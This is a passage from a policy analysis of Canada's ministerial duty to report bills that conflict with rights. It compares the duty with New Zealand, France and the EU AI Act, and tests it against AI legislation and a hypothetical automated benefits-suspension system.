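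New Zealand's governments accept political damage that Driedger thought no government could accept, and most of their bills reported as inconsistent with rights have become law. If Canada copied this system, the House would learn more about the bills it passes, but the reports would do less political damage, so ministers might stop worrying about them.

### Strong review before and after

The Federal Court noted that no jurisdiction in McLean's study had extremely strong protections both before and after enactment. Because Canada relied on its courts, the judge thought its ministers could have more flexibility, and he treated this as support for the credible argument test.

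The sample is too small for that conclusion. Canada was the only country in the comparison where, according to the judge, courts could strike down laws for breaching guaranteed rights. Any link between strong courts and weak early review therefore rests on one country, the one whose review he was judging.

France, which is outside the Commonwealth, is a counterexample because it has demanding legal review both before and after Parliament passes a bill. Its Council of State advises on every government bill before cabinet adopts it. The Constitutional Council can strike down provisions after Parliament passes them but before they take effect, and since 2010 it has also been able to strike down laws already in force.

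Even within the Commonwealth, the two kinds of review can both become stronger. Gardbaum's *A Comparative Perspective on Reforming the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act* describes a model that aims to make legislatures more sensitive to rights while giving courts more power than they had under complete parliamentary supremacy. Parliament still has the last word, so the model does not disprove the judge's claim about *extremely* strong protections, but it does make the relationship between the two kinds of review look less like a trade-off.

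New Zealand's High Court made the country's first formal declaration that a law was inconsistent with rights in July 2015, although the judge wrote in March 2016 that the courts had no express power to make one and that some judges had suggested they might be able to. Since 2022 the Attorney-General has had to notify Parliament of such declarations, according to Scoop's *New Zealand Bill Of Rights (Declarations Of Inconsistency) Amendment Bill*. The *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990* also provides for the responsible minister to report on the government's response. The section 7 duty stayed in place.

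There is still a reasonable argument for the judge's view. Early mistakes do less damage if courts can correct bad laws, so a government can more safely test an uncertain point. But somebody has to bring the case, and people may live under the law for years before a court decides it. A government whose law a court could strike down also has more reason to want an honest warning beforehand.

### What the power to strike down changes

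New Zealand's 2010 ban on voting by prisoners shows how little a report can do where courts cannot strike down laws. The Attorney-General reported that the ban was inconsistent with the Bill of Rights, but Parliament passed it. In 2015 the High Court reached the same conclusion and issued its first declaration of inconsistency, but the law remained valid. According to Palmer's *What the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act Aimed to Do*, the government made no public response at the time.

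Geoffrey Palmer introduced the Act as a minister. Twenty-five years later, he wanted courts to be able to invalidate laws, and would let Parliament override them only by a 75% vote or with voters' approval in a referendum. By contrast, the current Attorney-General argued in the New Zealand Government's *Speech to the Law Association* (2026) that Parliament should make significant policy choices and that courts should resist attempts to reopen them.

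The law on punishment shows the difference from Canada most clearly. No Minister reported the Canadian parole law in *Whaling*, but the Supreme Court stopped the law from punishing prisoners a second time. New Zealand's Attorney-General warned Parliament about double punishment in the sex offender bills, but New Zealand courts could not have invalidated them.

New Zealand's numbers are therefore an imperfect guide for Canada. A Canadian government has more to fear from an adverse report, because a court could use similar reasoning to strike the law down. Even with New Zealand's threshold, Canada would probably get fewer reports than New Zealand, because its ministers would have a stronger reason to fix a clause or decide that it was justified.

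For the same reason, each Canadian report might have more effect. A New Zealand minister can ignore a report and keep the law, but a Canadian minister who did so would risk losing the law in court after spending years and a good deal of money putting it into effect. New Zealand has passed most of the government bills that were reported, but this may therefore understate the effect a report could have in Canada.

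Canada's system is much closer to New Zealand's when a bill uses the notwithstanding clause, because a Canadian court then has to leave the law in force, much as a New Zealand court would. Only members of Parliament could stop such a law, so a report would matter most before they voted.

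## Whether the same review would work for AI law

Canada's review works best on an AI law when the threat to rights is in the wording. A lawyer can see from the text that a bill bans some kind of speech, forces companies to disclose information, lets inspectors search a building, sets large penalties or denies people a hearing. The lawyer can do this without knowing how a chatbot works, and can compare the clause with decades of rulings on tobacco, banking and food.

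Bill C-34 contains both easy and difficult cases for a rights review. Social media companies would have 24 hours to take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, according to Osler. Those categories are fairly precise, and few people would defend the content. The duty to reduce the risk of "harmful content" is broader, and the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms argues that its vagueness will encourage companies to censor too much. An examiner may disagree, but can at least find the disputed words in the bill.

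A duty to disclose something can also limit expression. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made tobacco companies print health warnings without naming the government as the source. If a bill made chatbots display an official warning about their risks, an examiner who knew that case could suggest adding the government's name, which would fix the problem before anybody sued.

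Rules on searches and hearings are just as easy to check. A clause that lets inspectors enter "any place" with AI equipment would include an employee's home unless the drafters excluded homes or required a warrant. If a regulator can shut down an AI service immediately, the examiner should check whether the owner has a way to respond. The Canadian Bill of Rights may require one even where the Charter does not.

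### People harmed by private AI

The examiners look for provisions that violate rights. They do not have to ask whether a bill protects people well enough from private companies, because the Charter binds legislatures and governments, not businesses. An AI bill that imposed almost no duties would limit almost nobody's rights, so it would pass the review more easily than a strict one.

Bill C-36, the 2026 privacy bill, shows how the review can miss a loss of protection. The Government of Canada (2026) promises more transparency about automated decision systems. But the law firm Torys (2026) points out that companies would have to give notice only if a system's prediction, recommendation or decision could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on someone. The failed Bill C-27 would have required notice of any impact. Some people would therefore get less information than under Bill C-27,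 but an examiner would have no inconsistency with the Charter to report, because the Charter does not require companies to give these notices.

Parliament can sometimes violate the Charter by leaving something out of a law. A college in Alberta fired Delwin Vriend because he was gay, and the province's human rights law did not cover sexual orientation. In *Vriend* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the omission was discriminatory and read the missing protection into the law. An examiner should therefore notice if a bill against biased hiring software covered race but not disability.

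The Charter gives much less help to people whom no law protects. In *Sharma* (2022), a majority of the Supreme Court held that governments have no general duty to pass laws to remedy social inequality. Courts have not ruled out every claim that a government must act, but such claims are hard to win. In any case, if the government introduces no bill on AI hiring tools, the Minister has nothing to examine.

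The Charter can apply to a private organization when it does the government's work. In *Eldridge* (1997), the Supreme Court applied it to hospitals that delivered a provincial health program, even though they were not part of the government. By the same reasoning, a department that hires a company to run its benefits software would probably remain responsible for Charter violations.

### Rules that nobody has written yet

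The Minister judges a bill as it stands on the day it is examined, but AI products can change a lot while the law stays the same. Suppose a bill lets inspectors demand a chatbot company's records. If people use the chatbot mostly for homework, the records reveal fairly little. If it later starts managing their email and bank accounts, the same clause lets inspectors see much more of their lives, and nobody has to examine the clause again.

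The review also comes before the government has made many of the important decisions. Geist counts roughly 50 that C-34 leaves to cabinet or the new Digital Safety Commission. When Marc Miller, the minister responsible, was asked what a platform would have to do to escape the ban on under-16s, he replied that Canada needed a regulator to write "precisely these guidelines".

One government member defended this approach by saying a bill that covered every issue would run to 1,500 pages. Geist found that implausible, and it probably is. Still, Parliament does need to delegate some technical rules, and the examiners can reasonably accept that. The problem is that lawyers can honestly approve a broad power that they expect somebody to misuse.

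In *Little Sisters* (2000), the Supreme Court found that customs officers had discriminated by repeatedly holding up books on their way to a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver. But it upheld most of the customs law because the officers could have applied it fairly. Lawyers examining a power to regulate AI can reason the same way, since a power is not usually unconstitutional just because it could be used unconstitutionally.

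### A benefits clause, from draft to daily use

Suppose the government wants to use software to suspend benefit payments to people who may not qualify. Its bill provides that a minister "may use an automated system to suspend a benefit, in accordance with the regulations". The regulations will set out when the system can suspend a benefit and what happens next.

| Stage | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
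| Risk rating | Lawyers see that people could lose money without a hearing | Caught, but hidden from Parliament |
| Cabinet | Ministers learn of the risk and approve the bill | Caught, but hidden |
| Drafting | The department leaves the safeguards to regulations | Hidden |
| Decision on reporting | The Minister of Justice makes no report | Missed |
| Charter Statement | Members read about equality and privacy, but not the Bill of Rights | Partly caught |
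| Committee | Members let the system recover past payments too | Missed by certification |
| Draft regulation | Lawyers warn that notice comes too late | Caught, but hidden |
| Launch | Officials choose a cut-off that produces many errors | Missed |
| Software update | Errors rise for one group | Missed |

The lawyers would probably quickly notice the lack of a hearing. Section 2(e) of the Bill of Rights would apply, because stopping a person's benefit determines that person's rights. If the lawyers put the chance of losing in court at 40%, and thought a loss would force the government to repay thousands of people, the measure would score 8 out of 9 on the grid the department used in the late 2000s.

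Drafting is the best chance to fix the clause. The drafters might propose two weeks' notice and a decision by a human official before any payment stops. The sponsoring department might object that people committing fraud would collect two more weeks of benefits, and offer to deal with notice in the regulations instead. The concern about fraud is real, but the House would see only the words "in accordance with the regulations" and would not learn that the department had rejected a safeguard.

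The Minister would then have a good reason not to report the clause. The regulations could still require notice, so a court might well uphold the power and strike down only a bad regulation made under it. The same reasoning applies under the more-likely-than-not test, so lowering the threshold would not require the Minister to report this clause, even though it has an obvious rights problem.

A Charter Statement could tell members that the system might affect equality and privacy. If the department followed its approach to C-27, it would add that the regulations must comply with the Charter. The statement would not have to mention the Bill of Rights guarantee of a fair hearing, the right most obviously at stake.

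In committee, a government member then proposes letting the system recover past payments as well as suspend future ones. A software error could now leave people owing thousands of dollars. Justice lawyers would probably review the amendment if cabinet supported it, but judging by past practice, the House would not get a new certificate.

A year later, the department drafts a regulation under which the system suspends a payment when a recipient's risk score passes a level "set by the Minister". The recipient gets a letter the same day and has 30 days to ask an official to check the decision. Justice lawyers may well warn that a letter the same day is too late for someone who needs the money for rent. Their warning goes to the department, which can keep the rule.

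Lawyers reviewing the regulation cannot assess the system's score, because the regulation does not contain it. Suppose a million people receive the benefit, and 20,000 of them do not qualify. The system correctly flags 90% of those 20,000, or 18,000 people. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 980,000 who do qualify, or 29,400 people. About 62% of the suspensions would then be mistakes, and lawyers could not find that error rate in the bill or the regulation. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that its system clears 97% of eligible people.

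Departments might catch the problem before launch, since the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires them to assess their systems and test them for bias. But suppose the supplier later updates the software, and the error rate for 100,000 eligible recent immigrants rises from 3% to 9%. That would cause 6,000 more wrongful suspensions and create a serious equality problem without any change to the legal text.

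A government may not think it needs a new law. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare recipients' debts by spreading their annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. The government had not changed the law first, so there was no bill to examine. In a 2019 court case, it conceded that it had no proper legal basis for a debt based only on this averaging.

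### A lower threshold

Under a more-likely-than-not test, the House might receive a report on, for example, a broad duty to give private chatbot conversations to the police. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that changing the threshold would have a "real, practical effect", which was one reason it let Schmidt bring his case.

The main drawback is mistaken reports. The appeal judges thought constitutional law was so uncertain that the Minister could reliably report a bill only if nobody could credibly defend it, according to Law Times' summary, *Report need be made only when no credible argument*. That objection is stronger for AI because courts have decided very few cases about it.

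The Federal Court recorded a partial answer from Schmidt, who suggested that where there are few precedents, examiners should be more willing to conclude that a provision is probably consistent. That would reduce mistaken reports, but it would also make his test less demanding for new kinds of law. Adopting it might therefore matter less for AI law than for criminal law, where the precedents are clearer.

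### Published reasons

If the Minister had to publish reasons for every bill, members would get the analysis that the certificate leaves out. The cost would be modest. The Department of Justice Canada recorded 2,431 hours and about $503,000 for Charter Statements in 2022–23, though this left out some lawyers' time. Even if full reasons cost five times as much, the total would be about $2.5 million a year.

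Requiring the government to give reasons would not make those reasons candid. The department's own evaluation concluded that Charter Statements will "never identify an inconsistency", since the Minister would do that in a separate report. To get anything more useful, Parliament would have to require the best argument against the bill, the alternatives the government rejected, and an analysis under the Bill of Rights as well as the Charter. The government would probably raise its usual objections about frankness and lawsuits.

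AI bills also need a list of the safeguards that the government plans to put in regulations. For the benefits clause, the list might include "notice before suspension" and "review by an official". Members could then propose putting either one in the bill itself. The list would take almost no work to prepare and would not reveal legal advice, but it would help only if members used it.

### Irwin Cotler's independent examiner

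Irwin Cotler, a former Minister of Justice then in opposition, proposed taking the opinion away from the government. His House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-537* (2013) would have given the job to the Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel, the senior lawyer who works for each House. It would have worked like this:

1. The Law Clerk of the House where a bill started would examine it, with help from the Library of Parliament.
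2. The Law Clerk would have 20 sitting days to examine a government bill, and usually up to 45 for other bills.
3. The test would be whether a court would find a problem "on the balance of probabilities".
4. The Law Clerk would confirm that every bill had been examined, and report any likely inconsistency with a short summary of reasons.
5. The Speaker would present the report to the House or the Senate.

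Cotler told the House that members needed to know whether bills were constitutional because they had to uphold the Constitution and oversee public spending (openparliament.ca's *Constitution Compliance Review Act*). His bill covered the whole Constitution, including the division of powers between Parliament and the provinces. This coverage could matter for AI because provinces regulate much of employment, health care and consumer protection.

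The deadline would have helped with C-34. The government introduced the bill in June, fewer than 20 sitting days before the summer break, so the Law Clerk's report would probably have been due in early October, before the main debate on October 21. But Cotler's bill did not stop either House from voting before the examination was finished, so a government in a hurry could have passed a bill before then.

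The wording was also too broad. The Law Clerk would have reported a provision likely to "infringe, limit or violate" the constitutional texts or their purposes. Because the Charter allows justified limits, a Law Clerk who read "limit" literally might report almost any rule about online speech, even one that a court would easily uphold. Members would soon stop paying attention to such reports. Parliament could fix this by restricting reports to provisions that a court would probably find unjustified.

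An independent examiner would also know less. The House's Law Clerk would not see the cabinet papers or the milder options the sponsoring department had rejected. The Law Clerk would have a conflict of interest too, because that office drafts bills for members outside cabinet and would have to examine its own work. But a prime minister would find it harder to dismiss the Law Clerk than a minister over an unwelcome report.

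For AI law, the larger gap is that C-537 did not cover regulations or amendments. The Law Clerk would have examined the benefits clause but not the rule allowing a letter on the same day. The bill also exempted appropriation bills, which authorise spending, so Parliament could have funded an AI system without this review.

The House never debated C-537, because Cotler did not win the draw that decides which private members' bills it considers. The Federal Court still used the bill in 2016 as an example of the proper way to change the system. The bill would also fit the court's view that Parliament should rely on its own lawyers for advice.

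### Making the government answer

A report has little effect if nobody has to discuss it. Parliament could require a committee hearing or a written reply from the responsible minister. New Zealand has sent its critical reports to committees since 2014. The requirement would mainly take up committee time, which is limited.

What triggers a hearing would matter more than how long it lasts. If only an inconsistency report from the Minister could trigger one, there would have been one hearing since 1960. A report from an independent examiner or a request from a fixed number of members would be a better trigger. An old Canadian model for the members' request is the rule in the original Bill of Rights that let ten members force a debate on an emergency proclamation.

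A minister can still give an empty answer, as Miller did on exemptions. But a duty to reply would at least put that answer on the record before members vote on whether to grant the power.

### Amendments, guidelines and later checks

Lawyers could examine a bill again before its final vote if a committee had changed anything that affects rights. This second review would catch the power to recover past payments in the benefits example. It would also end some confusion about whether the department's risk rating still applies once a bill is before Parliament. The Federal Court wrote in one passage that it does not, and in another that the rating might continue if members propose amendments.

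Reviewing amendments would cause delay, because governments often make deals on them at the last minute. Parliament could exempt minor changes and allow a few days to review the rest. Such a review would still not help with safeguards that both the bill and its amendments left to regulations.

A review of guidelines would cover documents like the one C-34 requires on telling the police about violent threats. It could apply to any document the Commission would use to decide whether a company had broken the law. Lawyers could check each new version of a technical standard before it became binding in Canada.

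Examining guidelines before publication would slow down advice that companies may need quickly. A regulator could also avoid the examination by giving its views in speeches or private meetings, which would be worse for everyone except the companies present. A short examination after publication would give regulators less reason to do that, although a bad guideline might affect people before anyone corrected it.

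Because AI changes after a law passes, Parliament could require a new examination after three years, with evidence on errors, complaints and effects on different groups. It could also make a power expire unless members renewed it. According to Geist, Conservative member Tamara Kronis complained that C-34 had no expiry date for restrictions that the government called temporary.

An expiry date puts much more pressure on a government than a review does, because the government loses the power if it does nothing. But it could also end a useful protection during an election or a political dispute. Software can also change a lot in three years. For the benefits system, it would make more sense to require a check after any major update or rise in successful appeals, with the scheduled review as a backup.

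### A delay or a veto

Parliament could bar a final vote until, say, 15 sitting days after a report. Civil liberties groups and outside lawyers would have time to respond, and the government would have to defend the clause for several weeks. An exception for emergencies would be sensible, but a government could overuse it. The delay also wouldn't apply to a bill that never got a report.

A veto is the only one of these remedies that could stop a bill. Giving it to an independent lawyer would avoid Fulton's objection to putting so much power in one minister's hands, but an unelected official could then block a law that most members wanted and a court might have upheld.

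As a less drastic option, Cabinet can already ask the Supreme Court for an opinion on a law before bringing it into force. That would work fairly well for a ban on under-16s having social media accounts, because the judges could see most of what the ban would do. It would work badly for the benefits clause, because the judges would have no evidence of how the software treated anyone.

### Assessing the system instead of the law

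Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess how an AI system would affect people's rights before first using it. This fundamental rights impact assessment is required mainly of public bodies and private providers of public services, but also of companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It therefore covers some private uses that Canada's review misses.

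The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, how often, and for how long. It has to identify the people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to a regulator and updates them when important facts change.

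The Act treats systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits as high-risk, so Article 27 would clearly apply to the example. A careful assessment should cover who might lose payments by mistake and whether an official can restore them quickly. The department should also reassess the system when an update changes the error rate for immigrants.

The EU assessments were due to begin on August 2, 2026, along with the other duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. By late July, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A public body that started using a benefits system now would have almost a year before Article 27 applied.

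Although the amendments weakened some rules, they also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start last, in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

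The digital rights network EDRi was relieved that the assessments had survived pressure to weaken or remove them. But organisations can now refer to the assessments they make under data protection law, and EDRi warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is reasonable, but a data protection assessment alone would not be enough, because a benefits system can keep everybody's data secure and still stop the wrong people's payments.

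Article 27 also leaves the assessment to the organisation that wants to use the system, and does not make it wait for the regulator's approval. Canada's directive has the same weakness. A department under pressure to cut fraud may well underestimate the harm its system could do.

The European assessment also does not replace a review of the law, because an organisation can study a system's risks thoroughly without asking whether Parliament should have allowed automatic suspensions. In the benefits example, Canada would need lawyers to examine the power and the regulation, and people with access to test results to examine the system, because neither group could do the other's job.

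### The case for a duty that only reports

Much of AI law is new, so the people examining it will sometimes be wrong. After a mistaken report, the government has to defend the bill and may lose some votes, but members can still pass it, whereas a mistaken veto would block it. Elected members also have to weigh things that a rights lawyer may not, such as the number of people a safety rule would protect.

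A veto would also affect regulation more than inaction. The Justice Centre wants Parliament to reject C-34 as an unjustified limit on rights. An examiner who agreed and had a veto could block the whole bill, including the protocols for chatbot users in crisis over self-harm, suicide or violence described in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). But the examiner could do nothing about a government that left chatbots unregulated. People who want strong AI safety laws therefore have a reason to be wary of a strong veto.

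A reporting duty may also improve bills before anyone outside government sees them, as the Federal Court believed. If so, the duty can protect rights with little effort, and courts can still deal with the mistakes that remain.

### The case against it

A duty to report is useful only if somebody reports, and that has happened once in more than 60 years. According to the CCLA, Schmidt claimed that his superiors consistently ignored serious concerns about Charter compliance. The courts never tested that claim, because they ruled only on what the law required. The judge who rejected Schmidt's interpretation still wrote that there was "no doubt the reporting mechanism is weak".

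Leaving the remaining mistakes to the courts is especially hard to defend when the decisions are automated. The imaginary benefits system would wrongly stop 29,400 people's payments in its first round. Few of them could afford a constitutional case over a month's benefits, and some would not know that software had made the decision. By the time a court ruled, they might have missed a rent payment or borrowed money at high interest.

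The case for reporting alone also depends on members of Parliament getting the report. For most regulations they do not, and an AI law may do most of its harm through regulations. Publishing the lawyers' warnings on regulations and giving members a short period to object would solve much of this problem without giving anyone a veto. These steps would not catch a bad software update. That would require testing the system while people are using it.
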